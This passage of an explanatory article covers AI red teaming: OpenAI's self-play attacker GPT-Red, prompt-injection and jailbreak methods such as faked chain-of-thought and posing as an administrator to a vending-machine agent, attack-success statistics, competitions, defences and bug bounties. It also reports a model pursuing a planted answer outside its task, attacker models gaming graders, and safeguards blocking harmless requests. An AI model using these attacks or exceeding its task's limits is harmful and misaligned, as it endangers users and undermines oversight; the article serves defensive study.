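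The method is self-play, in which an attacker model, GPT-Red, and a group of defender models train against each other. Each round starts with an ordinary task for one defender, such as finding a document or repairing some code. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender upload a secret key. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Once GPT-Red submits a final version, the program inserts it into the task and the defender continues from there.

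GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack follows the rules and achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task. If the defender didn't have to complete the task, it could score well by refusing to do anything. The program then adjusts both models and starts another round. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another.

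Rewards for jailbreaks work differently, because answers vary in how harmful they are. A grader compares the defender's answer with the most harmful answer possible, and GPT-Red gets a higher reward the closer the two are. The program rejects an attack that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. It also rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

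Each training environment has its own threat model, which sets out what GPT-Red can control and what counts as success. In a browsing task, it may alter the text of one website. In an email task, it may write the body of one message, and in a coding task, it may edit certain files but not the user's instructions to the agent. If it replaces an image, the new image must still contain the facts the defender needs for its task. GPT-Red can usually see the user's latest request and the material it is about to alter, and it can query the defender only a limited number of times. An attack that breaks these rules receives no reward, so training does not reinforce tricks that a real outsider could not use.

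In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. In a test with nine of them, an attack that beat one defender often failed against others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

The attacks also became more sophisticated. Early in training, the attacker told the defender to disregard its instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's chain of thought, so that the defender would mistake the attacker's plan for its own and carry it out. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that such attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time. GPT-Red also learned to use its queries efficiently. To find a secret PIN, it repeatedly divided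 the possible numbers into groups and tested which group contained the right one.

A program that learns from a score may learn to exploit the scoring. In one of OpenAI's environments, the defender was instructed never to use special symbols, and an attacker model learned to win by asking for an answer in Chinese, because the automatic grader counted Chinese characters as a violation. An attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained learned to repeat a target phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing useful about the defence. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand. A company that counts automated successes without reading some of them may try to fix problems that don't exist.

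OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company and separate from the models it releases, so that real attackers don't gain access to GPT-Red's skills. The company uses GPT-Red's attacks to train and test its models, and says the training has made the models harder to attack. A well-funded adversary could still train a similar model, because OpenAI has published the method in some detail.

### GPT-Red against human testers

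OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran and described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human testers.

The two sides worked under quite different conditions. The people attacked in the original competition, while GPT-Red, which had trained at length against OpenAI's models, attacked in a copy that OpenAI had built. The people could switch freely among 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves, so it drew fewer attempts than most of the others. Nobody had asked the participants to break GPT-5.1 in as many scenarios as possible, and a team with that assignment would probably have scored well above 13 percent.

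Another OpenAI result suggests that the human figure is easy to match. GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker or a chance to test its attacks, did about as well as people who could watch the agent respond and try again. When OpenAI let GPT-5.5 test and revise its attacks, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. Some of GPT-Red's advantage over people therefore comes from testing many drafts quickly, which any capable model can do with the right tools. GPT-Red's special training helps most with difficult targets. On ten data-theft tasks against OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones.

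The comparison covers only part of a red team's work. For each scenario, the organisers had already decided what the agent would be doing, where the attacker could insert text and which harmful action counted as success, so GPT-Red only had to find words that worked. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) quotes Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, praising it for this specific skill as "very, very good at finding exactly what will work". Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is limited, and note that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

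Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had compared their human competitors with the search program on 29 scenarios, and the people did better. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. The people also needed fewer queries. But the researchers counted hundreds of people as a single attacker and ran the program only once per scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the program did better than the other two. The outcome of such a contest depends heavily on how many people take part and how the organisers count their successes.

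The two studies cannot be combined to show a trend, because their attackers, targets and rules all differed. Still, it would be unwise to assume that skilled people remain better than machines at wording an attack once someone has defined the goal.

### The vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working business. A vending machine in its office, produced by the company Andon Labs, runs on an AI agent called Vendy that talks to customers over the messaging service Slack, keeps track of stock, sets prices and orders products. OpenAI gave GPT-Red three goals:

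- reduce the price of an expensive item in stock to 50 cents, the lowest price allowed;
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents;
- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation in which it could try messages and see which actions the agent took. After many attempts there, it sent its attack to the real agent and achieved all three goals. False details in the attack made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested by the time of the announcement.

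The trial was more realistic than the competition scenarios, since GPT-Red attacked a live system without full knowledge of its model and software. It shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system. But an outside attacker would seldom have such an accurate simulation and would have to experiment on the live agent, where the operator might notice. The trial also involved only one system and no human testers for comparison. A person might well have tried the same attack, since posing as an administrator is an old trick.

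### What people still contribute

Someone has to decide what an automated attacker should try to achieve before it can start. People at OpenAI chose the vending machine and the three goals. For the email assistant, a tester who knows the company might realise that the most damaging leak would be a list of planned redundancies rather than a tax document.

Some harms don't involve an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied how chatbots respond to people in distress, including users who had lost a loved one or spoke of harming themselves. They are working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to define which responses are risky, because a program cannot score a harm that nobody has described. What counts as harmful can itself differ between countries. The team also tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the models' later training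 was only in English, their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. The researchers don't know whether this holds for languages with less training data.

People are also better at judging how serious a finding is. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can reliably spot hate speech or explicit sexual content but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, so they bring in experts for those. The importance of an attack can be hard to judge even when its success is easy to detect. An automated attacker could report 300 successful attacks on the email assistant, of which 290 reveal meeting titles through the same weakness and ten reveal salaries. Someone who understands the business has to recognise that the ten matter more.

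GPT-Red also had less training in attacks that unfold over several turns, attacks that use images, and jailbreaks, so people need to cover these areas for now. OpenAI told reporters that human testers would continue to work on multi-turn and image attacks. It plans to extend GPT-Red's training to all three areas.

It is harder to say whether machines can discover new kinds of attack. OpenAI considered imitation reasoning a new class when GPT-Red's predecessor came up with it, but other researchers found it independently at about the same time, and people used it in the public competition. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that make agents copy the injected text into their own emails and files, though only in simulation (Cross, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, 2026). Researchers had already described such worms in 2024. In both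 cases the machine found an important technique that no person had given it, though others found it too. Models can also help choose an attack's goals. OpenAI has used GPT-4 to brainstorm what an attacker might want, starting from a general category such as illicit advice.

For the email assistant, it would make sense for people to choose the harms, explore the product and find the first working attacks. An automated attacker can then look for variations and test them against each new safeguard, while people read a sample of its successes and decide which are serious. The reading can be unpleasant, since red teamers see far more disturbing material than most users. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that teams let people step away when they need to and support their mental health.

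## Measuring and reporting what the attacks show

### What a finding has to contain

Suppose a tester's fake IT notice has made the email assistant forward the dummy tax document. Her report should include the notice's exact wording, the system version and the assistant's settings, since the same notice may fail against a different filter. The product team also needs to know how often the attack worked, say in 12 of 50 tries, and what harm it did. Finally, the report should list what the attacker needed, which here was an employee's address and an afternoon's work. An attack that required an administrator's password and $50,000 of computing would be less urgent.

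A model's name may not be enough to identify the version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that works on Mythos may fail on Fable.

Claims about harmful output lead to disputes when they omit the model version, the full prompts or an explanation of what the output newly enables someone to do. A researcher sent Anthropic examples of harmful output that supposedly came from Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that the company concluded Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information that was already publicly available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Outsiders can check a claim for themselves if it includes all three details.

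One successful attack doesn't show how often that attack works. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where reruns worked comparatively often, the success rate was only somewhere above 50 percent. A tester who tries each attack once will therefore miss many that work half the time.

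### Ranking severity

The severity of a finding depends on who can carry out the attack as well as how often it works. Suppose one attack on an email assistant works nine times in ten, but only for someone who can already edit the company's shared templates. Another works once in fifty tries, but can be sent from any outside address. The second should probably rank as more severe, because any outsider can keep sending emails until one works.

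AI developers don't yet share a scale for rating how serious an attack is. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed one for jailbreaks that get hacking help out of a model, so that companies and governments could describe the risk in the same terms. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* reports that Anthropic developed the draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that it had just restored Fable 5 after a jailbreak led to a 19-day suspension. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Raters consider how much capability an attacker gains, how wide a range of tasks the jailbreak unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it.

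A prompt that gets a model to explain one well-known flaw should rank low on such a scale, and a paragraph that anyone could paste in to unlock every kind of hacking task should rank near the top. The scale fits the stolen tax document less well, because that attacker gains a file but no new ability. A company that wants to protect an agent still has to write its own ranking, based on what the agent can access.

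### How automatic graders miscount

When a red team makes thousands of attempts, it needs a program to identify which ones succeeded. The most reliable programs check for a visible event, such as a dummy document arriving at the tester's address. Dziemian and colleagues used such a program to compare the agent's commands with the harmful command the attacker wanted. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10, mainly on whether the agent had hidden its actions. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks.

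This definition of success strongly affected the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts. Only about half of those attacks also satisfied the second judge, so its published rate is 8.5 percent. For the email assistant, 16 percent would be the relevant figure, because the tax document is gone whether or not the employee notices.

Small grading errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack works in 0.5 percent of 10,000 attempts, and the grader mistakes one failure in a hundred for a success. It will count the 50 real successes and about 100 false ones. The reported rate will be 1.5 percent, three times the true rate, and two thirds of the reported successes will be errors. Graders can also miss real successes. One that searches outgoing mail for the document's unique phrase will miss a leak if the assistant translates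 or encodes the text. People therefore need to read a sample of the attempts graded as failures as well as those graded as successes.

### From one attempt to many

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. An attacker seldom stops after one attempt, so the chance of at least one success usually matters more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which gives:

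**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer cuts the success rate to 0.05 percent, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts to have the same chance, which is a real obstacle for someone typing by hand but a small one for a program.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that all have the same chance of success. Suppose a red team tests the email assistant in 40 scenarios, and attacks work 20 percent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 39. The average is still 0.5 percent. The formula predicts that 100 attempts on each scenario would break about 16 of the 40, but they would almost surely break only the weak one. The company needs to find and repair that scenario, because an attacker who finds it first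 will succeed on one try in five.

Real results show this kind of clustering. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If that rate had applied equally to all 37 scenarios in the results, and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Participants chose their own targets, so uneven effort accounts for some of the difference, but Opus 4.5 was probably also much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

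Anthropic's figures for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, which the website SuperAlign reproduces, show the same pattern. Without safeguards, attacks on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent with 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight attempts, so attacks on some targets evidently kept failing however often the attacker tried. With safeguards, the success rate for 200 attempts fell to 57.1 percent.

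Because the formula can be badly misleading, it is better to measure repeated attempts directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a test, in which automated attackers adjust their jailbreaks over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if none of them elicits unsafe help.

### What a clean result proves

A red team may also see no attack succeed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n trials without a success, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n, which is 1 percent for 300 trials and 0.3 percent for 1,000. At a rate of 0.3 percent, attackers who later sent 10,000 similar emails would still succeed about 30 times.

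Repeating the same few attacks adds little to the effective sample size. If the 300 trials were ten wordings sent 30 times each, and each wording tends either to work or to fail, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials with no successful attacks are consistent with a success rate as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The limit also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers tried. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the company makes its automated attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is. For example, the AgentDojo attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini until a program began revising it.

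The same caution applies when there is no attacker. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in the software surrounding the test. A model that went after this copy would be attacking something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at maximum reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, went after the copy 55.4 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns in the system card that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in the real world, since the test covered only two planted services in unusually hard hacking tasks.

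### Two public competitions

Two competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, produced much of the public evidence on how often attacks on agents succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, held in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked agents that had simulated tools. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to make it reveal another patient's records. The later competition, whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026, tested only indirect injections, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also concealed it from the user.

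| | 2025 competition | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the rankings |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Most and least resistant model in the 2026 ranking | – | Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) |

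In the 2025 competition, every model broke its rules at least once in every kind of scenario. In 2026, attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in about a third of them. Attacks succeeded at similar rates per attempt in both competitions, but these rates can't be used to measure progress because the models, attackers and rules were all different.

Readers can also mistake what a success rate counts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7 percent per user session, almost four times the rate per attempt. In the 2026 competition, 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions succeeded, but participants could try an attack freely and submit it for judging only when it looked promising.

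Prizes affect what people attack. The 2025 organisers paid for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Paying for the number of successes encourages people to reuse an attack that works, while a prize for the first break draws them to harder targets. In the 2026 competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, and a single template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The success rates therefore depend heavily on what a few dozen people chose to do. However, most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and the organisers found no clear link between a model's success rate and how many people attacked it, which gives some support to the ranking.

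The judging in 2025 was biased towards counting attacks as successful. Participants could appeal to human experts against an automatic judge's decisions, but nobody had a reason to appeal when the judge wrongly awarded a success. The organisers used a stricter judge when they later picked attacks for a benchmark.

The choice of scenarios can change a model's rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2 percent of attempts when it operated a computer through its screen, but in 8.9 percent when it used tools such as email. Three other models could not process images, so they were not tested in the screen-based scenarios. For an office assistant, the failure rate for tool use is a better guide than the overall ranking.

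Even that rate doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in an office. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to cause, which a stranger would usually have to guess. The organisers had also asked for filters outside the models to be switched off. But participants had only one turn to succeed, while a real attacker could send a series of emails.

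The attack success rate against a model also depends on when the model is tested. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 competition late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it, presumably because participants already had attacks that worked on other models. A model released after a competition has an advantage, because it faces only attacks developed against older models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that improvement may be real, but nobody had adapted the attacks to the newer model.

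Attacks also differ in strength according to the model they first beat. The collection's 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Most of the collection consists of attacks that first beat weaker models, so a new model can score well by resisting mainly easy attacks. The organisers also give each sponsoring company the attacks on its own models, which helps it fix weaknesses. But if the company trains a new model on those attacks, a later test that includes them will overstate that model's resistance.

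Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant model in the replay, with 2.5 percent of the attacks succeeding against it. The order of the lower-ranked models changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last. The large gap between the most and least resistant models is therefore better established than the exact order of the rest.

### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly at AI companies, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what testers should disclose. Some of the exercises lasted six or seven months, while in others hired members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers who were short of time tended to return to whatever was easy to break and left more difficult risks untested. Two thirds of the papers covered only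 harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and fewer than a fifth covered only harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data.

Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those led to the publication of a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all. None led a company to withhold its model. A company may have fixed what the testers found before releasing its model, but outsiders often could not tell whether it had. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming, which is loosely defined, as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that red teaming focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

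These are criticisms of how companies use and report red teaming more than of the attacks themselves. In all six exercises, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues ask that a report state at least four things:

- the resources that the testers used;
- whether they met goals set in advance;
- what the developer did about the findings;
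- what other evaluations the system has undergone.

They also want developers to name important risks that nobody tested. The competitions suggest that a success rate should come with its unit, the number of attempts behind it and its spread across scenarios. Readers would also need to know what the attackers knew, whether they could adapt, which safeguards were on, and whether a person checked the grader.

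By this standard, system cards improved during 2026, though unevenly. In March, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic published success rates for different numbers of attempts, and with safeguards both on and off. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra includes results for different numbers of attempts and 95 percent confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks. An attacker model wrote half of those jailbreaks, and OpenAI had kept that model's output out of training. OpenAI discloses that it ran the jailbreak tests without the product's other safeguards, and it warns readers not to compare the results directly with scores that appear only in earlier cards.

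The Astra card also shows how much the apparent risk depends on the unit of measurement. On OpenAI's own indirect injections, resistance rose from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent for Astra. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0 percent for Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra. Both results show a large improvement, but someone who saw only the first might think the problem had almost disappeared. Failure rates also depend on the type of attack. Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct injections, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), so its failure rate for indirect ones was about 75 times as high.

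Comparisons between companies are harder still. In mid-2026 VentureBeat warned readers against comparing Anthropic's figure of 31.5 percent with a competitor's robustness score of 0.963. Anthropic's figure was the share of attempts that succeeded when an attacker adapted to the model in 129 browser environments. The competitor had used known attacks on a single kind of system. Anthropic looks worse partly because it ran the harder test. Companies that publish the results of demanding tests risk bad headlines that they could avoid by publishing nothing. VentureBeat found no figure for prompt injection in Google's or Meta's cards. Google has published a method for measuring prompt injection, but it is not among the risk domains in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

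Short summaries omit most of this detail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" without giving a rate. The full card still has a gap of the kind Feffer and colleagues describe. In its discussion of prompt injection, OpenAI doesn't explain how many queries produced the 99.79 percent, or how much time and computing went into the attacks. Readers need the number of queries to judge how precise the rate is, and they need to know the effort to tell how much of the result comes from the model's strength and how much from the limits of the test.

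## Fixing the weaknesses and testing again

### Five repairs for one finding

The tester's fake IT notice made the email assistant forward the dummy tax document in 12 of 50 tries. The product team can reproduce the attack and now has to decide where to stop it.

| Repair | What it stops | What it costs | How an attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the notice's wording | Copies of this notice | Little, unless real IT notices use the same phrases | Rewords the notice |
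| Retrain the model on similar attacks | The notice and many variations of it | Time and computing, and perhaps some refusals of legitimate requests | Tries a kind of attack that the training left out |
| Screen mail with a classifier | Messages that resemble known injections | Some legitimate mail, and extra computing for every message | Writes an injection that reads like ordinary office mail |
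| Remove the permission to write to outside addresses | Theft by email to an outside address, whatever the wording | The assistant can no longer write to customers | Looks for another way out, such as an image link |
| Ask the employee before sending | Messages that she recognises as wrong | Interruptions | Makes the message look routine |

Blocking the wording of a successful attack is quick and worth doing while the team works on a better fix, because attackers reuse text that works. But the block won't work for long. Nasr and colleagues recall that developers once added the line "browsing: disable" to a model's instructions, and attackers learned to write "browsing: enable". Later defences that rely on instructions are more elaborate but have the same weakness. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the outside material to keep the model on task. It stopped nearly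 all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but hardly any of the adaptive ones. One successful injection presented the attacker's steps as a credential check required before the user's task. Repeating the user's request didn't help because the injected steps looked like part of it.

A classifier can catch more than one wording of an attack. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. Anthropic had trained it on artificial examples generated from written rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making certain restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. A public challenge in February 2025 then drew 339 participants. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge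 Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed all the levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many forbidden requests. Injections are probably harder to classify than questions about chemical weapons, because a note about a new office procedure may be either an attack or legitimate.

A second model can also check the assistant's actions before they are carried out. In OpenAI's coding product, a feature called Auto-review does this for certain risky commands. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Auto-review reduced unsafe outcomes on a test of computer use from 22.0 to 4.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4 to 1.8 percent for Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with.

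Asking for confirmation prevents some harms better than others. OpenAI gave its models a written policy on when to pause for the user's approval, then tested them on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions dropped from 38.0 to 7.4 percent, but its rate of data leaks dropped only from 14.1 to 8.8 percent. Astra's leak rate hardly changed (4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it). Such a policy also works only if the model requests approval. An injection that causes the assistant to forward a document might also cause it to skip the approval request, so the mail software should hold the message until the employee approves it.

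### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in its context. For the email assistant, this means planning as if the stranger could write the assistant's next command himself. If he makes it try to send the tax document to his own address, the mail software checks the address against the company's rule and rejects the command. The stranger's text may control the model's output, but no wording in the email can change the result, because the software applies a fixed rule to the address.

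*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches directly. An automated attacker revised its injections over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret in the test. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Filtering is easier with a few planted secrets than with a mailbox, though, because nobody can list every private fact in a mailbox in advance. For a mailbox, it is more practical to restrict where the assistant may send messages than what they may contain.

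The rule has to cover every way data can leave. Copilot could not send email, but EchoLeak still got data out through an image. If the company blocks outside addresses, it must also stop the program that displays the assistant's answers from loading images from unknown sites. The attacker may also try a different harm, such as deleting mail or sending a colleague a false payment request.

Ordinary software has flaws too, so it helps to have a second safeguard in case the first fails. When Microsoft's red team reached internal resources through an outdated video component, the product team updated the component to close the known flaw. The team also moved it into an isolated environment without access to the network's resources, which restricts what an attacker could do with another flaw.

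A sales team has little use for an assistant that can't write to outsiders, but a narrower limit may be enough. The company could allow messages only to people the employee has written to before, although a patient attacker could get onto that list by starting a harmless correspondence. Or it could block outside messages only during tasks in which the assistant has opened a stranger's email. Dziemian and colleagues, whose competition found attacks that worked on many models, also call for designs that restrict what agents can do and prevent outside text from steering them.

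### Training on generated attacks

Permissions cannot prevent every harm. An injection might make an email assistant leave an urgent message out of its summary, and permissions cannot block this because summarising requires leaving things out. The model itself has to resist such attacks. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks, insert them into ordinary tasks, and reward the model for ignoring the attack and finishing the task. OpenAI has used automated attackers in training each production model since GPT-5.3. For GPT-5.6, it used GPT-Red, the attacker it had trained by self-play.

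According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which imitate a model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections.

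A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests or doing less. OpenAI tested for this and found that Sol's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. But safeguards do sometimes block harmless requests. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra with its protections against biological misuse switched on. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99 to 95.3 percent.

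Sol's 0.05 percent result came against GPT-Red, an attacker whose injections OpenAI had used to train Sol. A different attacker may use methods that GPT-Red never tried. On the indirect attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, for example, Sol had an estimated 27 percent chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts, which nobody could have predicted from the 0.05 percent result.

Developers get better evidence by keeping some attackers out of training and using them only for tests. OpenAI did this with the automated attackers that tried to jailbreak Astra over several turns. These attackers were quite different from those used in training, but Astra still resisted them better than earlier models had, so some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar attacks. But OpenAI developed the test attackers too, and outsiders may think of attacks that neither set of attackers tried.

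### What to retest, and when

After a repair, testers rerun the original attack many times, because even if the fake notice fails 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 6 percent. They then try variations, and someone who knows how the repair works looks for a new way past it. The team also runs ordinary tasks to check that the repair hasn't made the assistant ignore real IT notices. Finally, they add the original fake notice to the regression tests.

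OpenAI's tests of Astra's safeguards show why regression tests are not enough. OpenAI first replayed old jailbreaks and found no significant setbacks. It then tried systematic variations of known attacks, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. But when it searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it went on to address these jailbreaks. The searchers could see the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers cannot.

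The company should test the email assistant again when any of these things happens:

- **The model changes.** A better model can be worse in one respect. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.
- **The assistant gets a new tool or permission.** If it can now read calendars, a stranger can hide instructions in a meeting invitation, even though the model is the same.
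- **Someone publishes a new attack.** It may matter even if it was aimed at another company's product. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one template worked on nine models.
- **An incident occurs.** The testers should reproduce what happened and look for the same weakness elsewhere.

Testing on a regular schedule also helps, since attackers don't announce every discovery. Dziemian and colleagues aim to hold new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. Old tests also need replacing. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection evaluations because recent models pass them almost every time. Developers can still use such tests to check whether an old weakness has returned, but a pass is no longer strong evidence that a model can resist new attacks.

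### Reports from outside

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a weakness and report it privately. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers prompt injections that make an agent leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes general jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for particular kinds of jailbreak. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exceptional critical findings now qualify for that sum. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company also plans a security sprint with outside researchers.

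Other programmes pay for different things. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks that get past the company's classifiers, and also tests whether its monitoring detects them. Google pays up to $30,000 for flaws in its AI products but, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, excludes content problems such as made-up answers. Google's examples of qualifying flaws include an injection that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker, quoted in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Gray Swan relaunched its competition platform in October with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the new contest as built for AI agents.

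OpenAI's 50 percent rule excludes attacks that worked once by luck, but also some dangerous ones. An injection that works one time in five has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent emails. The fake IT notice, which worked in 24 percent of tries, would not qualify. A company needs another way for people to report such findings, even if it doesn't pay for them.

Bounties also create work for whoever reads the reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes how large numbers of poor AI-generated reports make real flaws harder to find. Google froze its bounty programme for open-source software. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving many similar reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*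 (Hale, 2026). Staff could reject many bad reports faster if programmes asked for a complete attack that staff can replay.

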